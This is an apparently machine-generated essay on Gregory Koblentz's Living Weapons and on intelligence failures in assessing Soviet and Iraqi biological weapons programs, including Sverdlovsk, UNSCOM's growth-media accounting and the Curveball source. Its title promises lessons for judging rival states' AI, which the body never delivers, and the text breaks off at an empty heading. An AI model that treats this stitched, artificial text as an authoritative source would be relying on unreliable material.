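# Koblentz's Living Weapons: Intelligence Failures on Biological Programs and What They Suggest About Rival States' AI

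## The book and why biological programs are hard to assess

A biological weapons program is a state's organized effort to develop, produce or deploy disease-causing organisms or toxins as weapons against people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans such programs, but some states have run them in secret. Other governments have had to judge, usually from a distance, which states have programs and how advanced they are, and they have often judged badly. The United States underestimated the Soviet program for years, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq partly over biological weapons that Iraq did not have.

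In *Living Weapons*, Gregory Koblentz (2009) tries to explain why assessments of biological weapons programs go wrong. Koblentz is a political scientist who, when the book appeared, taught at George Mason University and helped run its graduate program in biodefense. Governments that want to gauge a rival's work on AI face a problem that looks similar, since the chips and skills involved also serve ordinary business, but Koblentz did not set out to answer how far the similarity holds.

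The argument took some years to reach book form. Koblentz (2003), *Pathogens as Weapons*, an article published in *International Security* while he was a doctoral candidate at MIT, covered the spread of biological weapons, deterrence, civilian control of the military, and threat assessment, which is the judgment of a rival's capabilities and intentions. His 2004 dissertation, also called *Pathogens as weapons*, kept the same four themes. The article's section "Flawed Threat Assessment" is an early form of the book's fourth chapter, on intelligence. In a short essay about the book for the website Rorotoko, also called *Living Weapons*, Koblentz wrote that agencies have a long record of error in both directions, but that US intelligence on the Soviet program, and on Iraq's before 1991, was "better than commonly understood". That qualification is often missing from summaries of his view.

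Koblentz recounts that during the Second World War the US military grossly underestimated Japan's biological program, while the Allies greatly exaggerated Germany's. The US military learned the extent of Japan's program only by interviewing captured personnel. In Germany, Hitler had forbidden the development of biological weapons, and scientists did very little offensive research.

### Where the errors come from

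Biological programs are hard to assess in large part because the same skills, materials and equipment serve civilian, defensive and offensive purposes. Koblentz calls this the "multiuse" nature of biotechnology. The more common term, which he used in the article, is "dual-use", but "multiuse" treats defense as a separate category. Sprinkel (2015), in a Lawfare review also titled *Living Weapons*, notes how easily a defensive program can turn into an offensive one. Governments cannot simply withhold the technology, because countries want it for economic development and, in Koblentz's view, export controls may slow a determined state but will not stop it. So the equipment spreads, and an outsider who sees it learns little about what its owner intends. Analysts can mistake a weapons plant for a vaccine plant if they are inclined to trust the owner, or the reverse if they are suspicious.

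Defensive work is even harder to interpret, because some of it has no civilian justification. Defenders handle dangerous pathogens and study how an attack might unfold, and a state with an offensive program can describe its work the same way. In September 2001, for example, the *New York Times* revealed that the Defense Department and the CIA had sponsored secret projects that included building a small production facility and testing a Soviet-designed biological bomblet. The agencies called the work defensive and legal, but Koblentz writes that the mix of capabilities and secrecy still raised questions at home and abroad about the American commitment to the treaty.

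States hide offensive biological programs because the treaty forbids them, most people find them revolting, and a biological attack depends on surprise. A defender who knows which agent is coming can stock vaccines and treatments, so exposure may greatly reduce the weapon's value. But companies also keep secrets to protect proprietary information, and defensive programs keep them to protect knowledge of their own country's weak points. Koblentz points out that the safeguards honest states demand for these purposes make it easier for a cheat to hide. They can also make an honest laboratory look guilty, as happened with the American projects.

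In intelligence, a signature is an observable trait that distinguishes a weapons program from legitimate activity, and offensive biological programs have few that outsiders can readily detect. Koblentz adds that advances in biotechnology have removed the need for the large dedicated plants and standing stockpiles that might once have provided clear evidence of a program. Analysts who find nothing may conclude that no program exists. But if they are already convinced that one does, finding nothing will hardly change their minds, because they would expect a program to be well hidden.

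Intentions are also hard to assess because photographs can't show them. The Allies were wrong about Germany because they misread whether its leadership wanted biological weapons, which German scientists could have developed. Koblentz holds that only knowledgeable insiders can supply information on intent, and that defectors, including senior figures from the Soviet and Iraqi programs, have provided the most significant breakthroughs. But even an insider near the top may be wrong in good faith. In 1975 a congressional investigation found that CIA scientists had kept a small stock of toxins that the president had ordered destroyed years earlier, so anyone who had inferred American holdings from the president's sincere intentions would have been wrong. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, is more hopeful about assessing a state from outside, arguing that political factors can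 shape a program's choice of agents, organization and military doctrine, and that analysts can identify and evaluate these factors.

The Biological Weapons Convention does little to relieve any of this. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, but it allows research, as well as work for protective or other peaceful purposes, which it does not define. It also has no provision for verification, which means checking by inspection, monitoring or intelligence whether a state keeps its word. Talks on a protocol to strengthen the treaty stopped in 2001, when the United States announced that it would not accept the draft. American officials complained that the proposed measures were too weak to catch a hidden program and too invasive to protect commercial and classified information. With multiuse technology, both complaints can be true. Advocates of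 a stronger treaty answered that even a low chance of detection would deter cheating, because biological weapons have so little military use that few states would run the risk. Koblentz rejects that premise, arguing that states deeply dissatisfied with their position do see a use for these weapons, particularly against stronger opponents.

A program can also be so small that its cost is easy to miss in a national budget. In 1999, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent $1.6 million building a test facility that could have produced biological agents. Koblentz also cites a congressional estimate of $10 million for a simple fermentation plant and a 1991 Defense Intelligence Agency figure of $100–200 million for Iraq's whole program. By comparison, plants that make fissile material for nuclear weapons cost hundreds of millions of dollars each.

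They don't show what a working weapon would cost. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that intangible factors hold programs back, above all how knowledge moves among the people doing the work, and that these factors hinder covert programs more because secrecy restricts that movement. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2015 book of the same name describes weapons development as difficult, protracted and expensive, with results that rarely match expectations whatever the investment. If that is right, a cheap facility is easy to overlook but also easy to overrate, and an analyst who counts equipment without asking whether the staff can use it will overestimate what the program can do.

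### What a piece of evidence is worth

A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. Suppose analysts put the chance that a site belongs to a weapons program at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. They then observe something, such as unusually tight security, that is 1.5 times as likely at a weapons site as at a civilian one. Under Bayes' rule, they multiply the odds by 1.5, which gives 1.5 to 4, or a probability of about 27%. The observation is evidence of a weapons program, but it raises the estimate only slightly.

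Suppose an insider reports that the site makes weapons, and that such a report is 25 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds rise from 1:4 to 25:4, and the probability from 20% to about 86%. The analysts would need about eight of the weaker observations to get as far, and those would have to be independent of each other, so several photographs of the same fence would not count separately.

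The ratio of 25 assumes a reliable insider. Suppose a truthful source would make this report half the time if the site were a weapons site and 2% of the time if it were not, while a fabricator would make it half the time in either case. If the analysts think there is a one in five chance that the source is a fabricator, the ratio drops from 25 to about 4.3, and the probability that the site is a weapons site drops from 86% to about 52%.

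Weak evidence also leaves an agency's estimate close to where it started. With the same 1.5-to-1 observation, an agency that starts at 5% ends at about 7%, and one that starts at 60% ends at about 69%, though neither has reasoned badly. Their conclusions depend mostly on their starting assumptions, so an agency that changes its assumptions can go from one kind of error to the other with little new evidence.

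A state's technical capability is also a poor starting point for judging whether it has a biological weapons program. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1993 that more than 100 states could develop biological weapons. In 2002 the State Department listed eight as violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Even if the department missed several, most of the capable states had no program.

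### The costs of error and the proposed remedies

Underestimating a rival's biological program leaves a country unprepared. Most vaccines and detection systems work only against particular agents, so defenders need to know in advance what the rival is developing. Koblentz estimates that developing a vaccine for biodefense usually takes eight to ten years, at a cost of $300–400 million, so a government that learns of a threat late cannot quickly catch up. Without credible intelligence, it also struggles to fund defenses or rally other states against a violator, and its inspectors do not know where to look. Even good intelligence can be hard to use, because the best of it often comes from spies and defectors whose information a government is reluctant to share.

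Overestimation leads to worst-case planning. Exaggerated fear of Germany spurred the Allies into crash programs for both offensive and defensive capabilities. Koblentz warns of a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself threaten others, who then respond in kind. Biodefense is prone to this because it looks so much like offense. A state that sees a rival's defensive program grow may take that as a reason to start or continue its own weapons program.

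The error can also lead to needless military action. The 2003 war is the largest example, and the article describes a smaller one involving chemical weapons. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which officials believed was linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda. Some in the administration doubted the intelligence, but fear of a catastrophic attack can make weak evidence seem sufficient. According to an account Koblentz quotes, the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, asked colleagues what they would say if they spared the plant and nerve gas were then released in the New York subway.

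To improve intelligence, Koblentz's article recommends that the United States and its allies seek human sources aggressively, use open sources more, and recruit more biotechnology experts from universities and industry. It also calls for a major research program on techniques for investigating suspected violations. The arithmetic above supports the emphasis on insiders, though Koblentz cautions that human sources are hard to verify and may pass on false information, deliberately or not. On staffing, Adalja's *Living Weapons*, another review named after the book, mentions that only six CIA analysts worked on biological warfare in 2003.

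Sprinkel lists the six proposals in the book's concluding chapter: stronger defenses against natural and man-made disease, more transparency about defensive and multiuse work, better intelligence and forensics, more cooperative nonproliferation programs, a revitalized Biological Weapons Convention and a firmer norm against the weapons. But Koblentz writes that better intelligence "will most likely not be sufficient to prevent surprise", a line Moodie quotes in *Science and Politics, People and Process*, a review for *Arms Control Today*.

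### Reception

Reviewers largely accepted Koblentz's diagnosis. Adalja thought the book's chief value was its analysis of intelligence, and singled out the tables, which in effect score agencies on whether they correctly identified production facilities. Cieslak (2010), a physician who had worked at the US Army's biodefense institute, praised the book in a review also titled *Living Weapons* for treating the Iraq estimates without partisan bias, but found it somewhat repetitive. Shimkus (2011), in a review with the same title in the *Naval War College Review*, called the book outstanding.

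The main dispute concerns verification. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq's weapons programs from 1991 to 1998, uncovered a biological program that Iraq had tried hard to hide. Amy Smithson's *Germ Gambits*, which Moodie reviewed alongside Koblentz's book, presents this as a challenge to the common view that the convention cannot be verified. Koblentz replies that UNSCOM was backed by sanctions, the threat of renewed force and extraordinary inspection powers, and that no large group of states would accept similar terms for themselves. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Smithson argues that skilled inspectors can find a hidden program, while Koblentz argues that a general treaty would not give them the conditions they need. UNSCOM's own inspectors were divided over verification.

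Sprinkel accepted the argument about multiuse technology and secrecy but doubted that the book was consistent on defense. It presents defense as inefficient in one place and as effective enough to make surprise essential in another. He thought defense was effective to varying degrees, depending on the agent. He also found the six proposals too brief to persuade.

An older article, *Nuclear Blindness* (1999), offers a different explanation of the failures. It argues that after the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969 and the convention followed in 1972, Western governments "went to sleep" as experts retired or moved on, intelligence desks closed and budgets shrank. That would make the problem partly one of neglect, and easier to fix than Koblentz's account implies. Neglect explains the underestimates better than it explains why analysts would see a program that did not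 exist, although a small staff may also be quicker to believe a bad source.

Moodie's main complaint about both Koblentz and Smithson was that they had not systematically tested their recommendations against the speed at which biology was changing, even though most of the policy tools they hoped to improve dated from the twentieth century.

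## US estimates of the Soviet program, 1969 to 1992

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons. He said this would not expose the country to surprise, because American intelligence would "watch carefully the nature and extent of the biological programs of others". But Koblentz quotes a 1970 report in which officials from several agencies called useful intelligence on Soviet production, weaponization and stockpiling "nonexistent".

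The Soviet biological weapons program dated from about 1928, but by the late 1960s it had stalled, and some commanders wanted to close it. Between 1969 and 1971 the leadership decided instead to rebuild it around genetic engineering. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) credits this decision mainly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, and Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the military's biological work. Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, his coauthor on a history of the program, that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological warfare. He wanted influence and money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West, and generals would pay for weapons. An analyst who considered only the Soviet military's needs would have missed this motive.

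### A weapons program inside a civilian industry

The new program's main cover was Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization founded in 1973 that developed and produced biological weapons. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein, which gave Biopreparat a cover story, or "legend", as Soviet officials called it. In 1974 the government also ordered a drive to develop biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry. A new institute full of microbiologists and fermenters could therefore pass as civilian, and some of its work really was.

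Biopreparat formally belonged to a civilian ministry, but a general headed it and it reported to the Ministry of Defense. Christopher Davis, in *Nuclear Blindness*, counts 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff at its height. He puts civilian work at little more than 15% of the activity at any site. Some of the sites were only workshops or garages. The Ministry of Defense probably employed another 15,000 people at its own biological facilities, which Biopreparat supplemented. The combined total of about 65,000 matches the figure that a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review takes from Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history.

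Secrecy inside the program was just as important. The biological program had a higher classification than the nuclear program, and even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the military planned to use the weapons. So a defector from Biopreparat could describe its laboratories in detail and still know little about the purpose of the work.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace the American response through declassified documents. The first public report appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, with few details and an estimate of thousands dead. The CIA treated a weapons accident as only one possible explanation. As more reports came in, analysts went back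 to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and learned that the defense minister had visited.

By March 1980 most of the agencies had concluded that an accident at the military facility in Sverdlovsk caused the disease outbreak there, and that there was a "high probability" that the facility still had an active biological weapons program. An interagency committee presented these findings in an *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, which the State Department later published. The State Department agreed that the accident involved stocks of biological agent, but did not think the evidence showed current production. Its dissent was reasonable, since a leak can show that a site held anthrax without showing what the anthrax was for.

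Soviet officials said the victims had eaten tainted meat. This was somewhat plausible, because anthrax occurred naturally in the region and veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The American account didn't explain why people kept dying for nearly two months, since analysts believed that inhaled anthrax killed soon after exposure. They therefore supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from cattle contaminated by the leak.

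The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime advocate of banning biological weapons, to review the evidence. He saw no sign of the intestinal anthrax that bad meat should have caused, and began to doubt the agency's sources, who mostly passed on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had also helped investigate a separate American charge, which proved unsubstantiated, that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. By 1988 he was calling the Soviet account "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. US intelligence analysts continued to reject it.

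The dispute ended only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the region in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush that the outbreak came from an accident at a biological weapons installation. Meselson then took a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. Local pathologists had saved autopsy samples, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, and these showed that victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson and colleagues (1994) found in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

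Researchers had also rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, so the leak alone could explain the late deaths. The agencies were right that there had been a leak, although they had misexplained the later deaths. Meselson had found a real weakness in their case but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The size of the release remained in dispute. Meselson put it between a few milligrams and a gram, which left open the possibility of defensive research, while the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated as much as 10 kilograms, far more than defensive work would need. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, gave more useful evidence of the facility's purpose when he described Compound 19 as an industrial producer of anthrax.

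### The defectors and the visits

By the mid-1980s the case against Moscow rested on much more than Sverdlovsk. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later site visits, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that Britain and the United States had gathered an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence pointing to an offensive program. The Defense Intelligence Agency argued in a public 1986 report that the Soviet effort was too large for any peaceful purpose and was rapidly adopting new biotechnology. But senior policymakers in London and Washington paid little attention until Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989.

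Pasechnik had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. After hearing from him, British and American intelligence doubled their estimates of the number of Soviet biological warfare facilities. Bush and British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited the two countries to send inspectors.

Negotiating the terms took months, and the institutes used the time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 a British-American team visited four Biopreparat sites that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technicians admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that contained milling machines were for grinding salt. Without Pasechnik's account, the inspectors would have had little basis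 for judging such stories.

A Soviet team toured four American sites that December. Alibek, who had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors. He knew about more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik did, though Leitenberg has warned that not all of what Alibek reported is right.

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia promised access to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. Teams visited four sites in 1993 and 1994, including Obolensk for a second time. At the other three they found features such as hardened production plants, aerosol test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. Kelly judges that these findings confirmed the Western assessment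 without providing a "smoking gun".

The process then broke down over access and reciprocity. Russia refused to open its military sites, which Kelly considers the core of the program. It also insisted on visits in return. Its inspection of two Pfizer sites in the United States alarmed the company, which let the inspectors in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The industry's anger later contributed to the US decision to reject the draft protocol in 2001. The talks had lapsed by 1996, and a last letter from the Russian foreign minister went unanswered.

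### What the Soviet leaders knew

In May 1990, under British and American pressure, Gorbachev signed a secret decree halting Biopreparat's research, development and testing. General Yury Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, inserted a loophole that allowed funding for the full range of its activities to continue. He also withheld the decree from the institute directors, so they could act on it only on orders from headquarters, which never came. According to Koblentz, the decree's main effect was to hide the work better from civilians in the Kremlin.

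A Western spy who stole the decree would have had an authentic record of the Soviet leader's orders but a poor guide to what Biopreparat was doing. Yeltsin described a similar experience after Sverdlovsk. He understood that the defense minister had been ordered to scrap the production facilities there and believed this had been done, but the military had moved the work elsewhere.

Jack Matlock, the American ambassador to Moscow from 1987 to 1991, thought the people at the top "probably did not know everything". *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a 2012 talk in which Leitenberg argued that Gorbachev had lied to the United States, and criticized Bush for not pressing him despite having intelligence that showed it. Both men may be right. Gorbachev ordered a halt to the work, so he knew that a program existed, but he may not have known how much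 of it survived his order.

### How good was the intelligence?

Koblentz's judgment that intelligence on the Soviet program was "better than commonly understood" fits the 1980s better than the 1970s. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, call the intelligence from 1970–1979 "meager and often of dubious value" and that from 1980–1990 only "a little less meager and of better quality". An unknown number of reports remain classified, so the agencies may have known more than outsiders can confirm.

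During the 1980s, US intelligence agencies were right that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, that the Sverdlovsk site was part of the violation, and that the program was adopting new biotechnology. But they missed about half of the facilities and underestimated how sophisticated the work had become. The plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, took over anthrax production after the Sverdlovsk accident and had an estimated capacity of 300 tons of spores in 220 days. American officials did not see the plant's full extent until 1995, after Kazakhstan had become independent.

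Davis is harsher about the same period, but much of his criticism concerns governments rather than analysts. In 1979, despite the outbreak, a senior British policy official still called the biological weapons threat "nebulous". Davis recalls that government technical experts took until 1989–1991 to persuade their own leaders that the program was real and important. His account does not excuse the neglect of the 1970s, but it agrees with Kelly's and partly supports Koblentz, since some of what looks like an intelligence failure was a failure to act on intelligence.

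Although the Soviet program was much larger than Western analysts thought, some Western claims overstated its capabilities. In 1982 the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had developed the "yellow rain" toxins and helped its allies use them, a charge that later proved unsubstantiated. Davis writes that intercontinental missiles carrying plague were available before 1985, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet Union never completed or tested such a system for its SS-18 missile.

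The purpose of the Soviet biological weapons is still unclear. In their history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not determine whom the Soviet Union meant to attack, or in what circumstances. Their informants came largely from Biopreparat, and the military's archives remain closed. Carus (2014), in a review of the book, points out that its more than 900 pages describe only two weapons, a bomblet and an aircraft sprayer. He finds it hard to believe that so large a program produced so little, but any claim that it produced more would be guesswork.

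### What Moscow believed about Washington

Soviet officials also misjudged the American program, partly because the United States deceived them. In the late 1960s, the Army and the FBI used a double agent to feed Moscow false information, including the claim that a vigorous American biological weapons program would continue. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake". Officials recognized the danger and ended it in the early 1970s, during the treaty negotiations, but they had no credible way to retract the false information.

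It probably strengthened Soviet officials' belief that Nixon had not given up biological weapons. They already assumed this because they would not have given up such weapons themselves. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research center, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials theorized that the work had moved to universities and private companies, and no tour of a closed military laboratory could disprove that. Nearly twenty years later, the Soviet team saw derelict bunkers and filling lines in Arkansas and claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve.

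Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence must have known that the American program was over. Yet every former weapons scientist he and Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings that claimed it was continuing. Military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities to the General Staff, whose reports to the Politburo then helped generals win money for the weapons they wanted. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were also seeking funds, and the claim of a secret American program was useful to them whether or not it was true. The double agent's false story reached Moscow shortly before the decision to expand the Soviet program, but influential people there already had their own reasons to want the program, so it is hard to know how much difference the story made.

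## US estimates of Iraq's program, 1990 to 2005

When the United States went to war with Iraq in January 1991, its intelligence agencies correctly believed that Iraq had biological weapons. As Koblentz notes, they knew enough for the military to vaccinate some troops against anthrax and botulinum toxin, the main agents in the Iraqi arsenal. But they badly underestimated the program's size. They thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 liters of agent, and Iraq later admitted to producing 30,165. Both figures appear in the *Case Study* of Iraq in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

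The agencies also missed the main production plant, al-Hakam, which had opened in the desert southwest of Baghdad in 1988, so the coalition did not bomb it. The coalition did bomb an infant formula factory at Abu Ghraib that it mistook for a key biological weapons site. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare* (2004), part of the final report by the team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, Iraq had by then hidden more than 180 filled bombs and missile warheads at five sites. Al-Hakam had little visible security, while Iraq's chemical weapons plant at al-Muthanna had air defenses and three perimeter fences. An analyst who expected a weapons plant to look heavily guarded would have identified al-Muthanna but overlooked al-Hakam.

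The program also changed quickly. Iraq began biological weapons work in the 1970s, closed the project in 1979 after finding fraud and little progress, and restarted it in the mid-1980s. In April 1990 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industries, ordered the scientists to produce usable weapons as fast as they could. Iraq filled and deployed most of its biological weapons in the next nine months, so even a good estimate from early 1990 would have been out of date by the war.

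Iraq's intentions were also hard to determine. In early January 1991 Saddam chose targets for the weapons, including Israeli cities. Koblentz writes that missile commanders had authority to launch chemical and biological warheads if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. Iraq meant this arrangement to deter its enemies, but it could not have deterred Israel or the United States because neither learned of it until 1995.

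Koblentz's favorable view of the intelligence on Iraq before 1991 is defensible if the test is whether the agencies knew that a program existed and which biological agents mattered most. But that knowledge was not enough to plan air strikes, and the agencies did poorly at determining where Iraq produced the agents and on what scale.

### How UNSCOM found the program

The ceasefire resolution of April 1991 gave Iraq 15 days to declare its biological weapons. Iraq denied having any. The resolution also created UNSCOM, which could inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others it chose. Economic sanctions gave Iraq a reason to cooperate.

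Kamel's staff spent that spring and summer hiding the evidence. They disinfected the plants, secretly destroyed the weapons, and made scientists sign a pledge not to talk to inspectors about producing biological agents, on pain of death. They then presented al-Hakam as a civilian factory for animal-feed protein and a bacterial pesticide. The plant went on to make about 40 tons of pesticide a year, but the cover story was weak. An Iraqi study found that the country needed 70 tonnes of the protein annually, while al-Hakam could make only kilograms. Farmers complained that the pesticide powder was so fine that it drifted away. A fine powder suits a weapon better than a pesticide, although the Survey Group found no proof that Iraq had made it fine for that reason.

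UNSCOM's inspectors visited al-Hakam in September 1991 and were suspicious, but could not prove what the site had been used for. Accounting later provided the evidence they lacked. In the autumn of 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists, UNSCOM reviewed all its information and tried to draw up a material balance, a comparison of what Iraq had acquired with what it had used and what remained. The review covered equipment and growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria.

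Iraq said it had bought the media for diagnosing disease in hospitals. But hospitals need little of it and usually buy it in packages of 100 to 500 grams, and Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The types were also wrong for diagnosis and well suited to growing anthrax. According to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, Iraq had imported 42 tonnes before 1991 and UNSCOM's monitors found 22 tonnes unused, leaving 20 tonnes unaccounted for. Other accounts put the imports at about 39 tonnes, which would leave the 17 tonnes that Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reported as in question that July. Either amount was far more than Iraq's hospitals would have needed.

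Iraq's large purchases of growth media were much stronger evidence of a weapons program than a fence or a fermenter, because a country without such a program would have had almost no reason to buy so much. The evidence also came from trade records and warehouse checks, without help from an insider.

The inspectors confronted Iraq with the imports in early 1995. UNSCOM (1995) reported to the Security Council that Iraqi officials offered that spring to resolve the biological questions, but only once UNSCOM agreed that all the other weapons issues were closed. On 1 July Iraq gave way and admitted that it had used the media to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax in bulk between 1988 and 1991. It submitted a full declaration on 4 August. Kamel then fled to Jordan, and Iraq withdrew the declaration less than two weeks after submitting it. Officials blamed Kamel for the concealment, admitted that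 Iraq had put the agents into weapons, and released a large collection of documents. Only about 200 of the items concerned biology, a small number for a program more than 20 years old. In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of al-Hakam.

### Inspectors or a defector?

Koblentz and Smithson disagree about who deserves credit for exposing the program. Koblentz holds that its full extent would probably have stayed hidden without Kamel's defection. Smithson, in *Germ Gambits*, argues that the inspectors forced the first admission themselves. The dates support both arguments, since Iraq admitted production weeks before Kamel left but did not admit to the weapons until afterward. UNSCOM (1999) divided its disarmament work into the periods before and after his departure.

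It is harder to say what would have happened without him. The inspectors had learned that Iraq had made anthrax in bulk, and they would certainly have asked where it went. Iraq's economy was also close to collapse by late 1995, and the Survey Group thought the hope of ending sanctions was a major reason for the disclosures. But Iraq had kept up its denials through four years of sanctions, so Koblentz's "probably" seems fair.

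Smithson and Koblentz disagree over whether other inspectors could repeat UNSCOM's success, and some of Smithson's own evidence supports Koblentz. Moodie notes that Smithson describes the inspectors' results declining as the Security Council's support weakened in UNSCOM's later years. Her *Annotation for Germ Gambits* also records that some former inspectors thought an ordinary arms control agreement very unlikely to allow challenge inspections as frequent as UNSCOM's, or the use of force to back them.

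The growth-media accounting might apply elsewhere better than UNSCOM's other methods, because it depends less on the threat of force. But it depends on suppliers, and in 1999 UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer questions about what Iraq had bought abroad.

Accounting was also better at exposing production than at showing that none of the product was left. UNSCOM reported in 1999 that it could not draw up a material balance for the biological program because it had no firm figures for either side of the balance. A former member of the program later told the Iraq Survey Group that about 550 kilograms of media that Iraq had declared "lost" had been used to make undeclared anthrax. Because Iraq had destroyed its weapons in secret, it could not easily prove that they were gone. When the inspectors left in December 1998, the gaps in the record could mean either that Iraq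 had hidden weapons or that it had kept or provided bad records.

### The 2002 estimate

For several years US analysts handled this uncertainty fairly well. In 1997 they judged that Iraq was still concealing parts of its old program but would probably not resume production until sanctions ended or the inspectors' presence shrank. After 1998 they could not easily tell whether activity at multiuse sites was related to weapons, and they acknowledged that they had no reliable intelligence of renewed production. In a 1999 estimate they went somewhat further and judged that Iraq was "revitalizing" the program.

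In October 2002, the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment for policymakers. They now stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and that most parts of its program were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war.

The main reason for the change was a single source, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* recounts that he turned up when spy agencies were desperate for new sources because the inspectors had gone. Germany's intelligence service controlled him and refused to give the CIA access. It passed his information to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

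His story was plausible. In 1987 two leaders of the Iraqi program had discussed a transportable production system, though the scientist in charge, Rihab Taha, said she had rejected the idea in favor of a fixed site. UNSCOM had found Iraqi military documents mentioning "mobile fermentation". Mobile plants would also explain why nobody could find any production.

Analysts also explained away evidence against the existence of the mobile units. When satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers had used, they speculated that the Iraqis had put it up temporarily to mislead US intelligence. The CIA told a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM" indicated that the units were well hidden. The WMD Commission observed that the analysts seemed never to have considered that the searches had failed because the units did not exist.

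The estimate's authors attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources. There were four, but three of them had supplied one report each:

| Source | What he supplied | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 reports on mobile plants | The CIA declared them fabricated in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | One report, in June 2001 | He contradicted it in October 2003 |
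| A source from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | One report that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories | The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a fabrication notice in May 2002, but analysts were using the report again by July |
| A fourth source | One report of fermenters on trucks and railway cars | The commission judged that he too "proved problematic" |

Analysts should have disregarded the exile group's source by October 2002, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had never recalled his report. Curveball's hundred reports all came from one man, so they could not corroborate each other. Other checks confirmed only details that he could have learned without knowing of any weapons program. For example, satellite images showed that buildings were where he said they were, but a CIA operations officer pointed out in December 2002 that this proved at most that he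 had been there.

The agencies had other warnings about Curveball. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer working with the CIA met him to check his claim that he had survived a fatal accident with a biological agent. The officer is the only American known to have met him before the war. Medical evidence was inconclusive. The officer reported that Curveball seemed to have a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although one reason the Germans had given for refusing a meeting was that he did not speak English. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a German representative called him "crazy" and said he might be making things up.

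None of this persuaded the CIA's weapons analysts, who trusted Curveball because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound. They called him "credible" in the estimate, apparently meaning only that such laboratories could work, but a policymaker would naturally have taken the word to mean that he was honest. The Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service saw itself as a "conduit", so it did not try to vet him.

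### Powell's speech and the trailers

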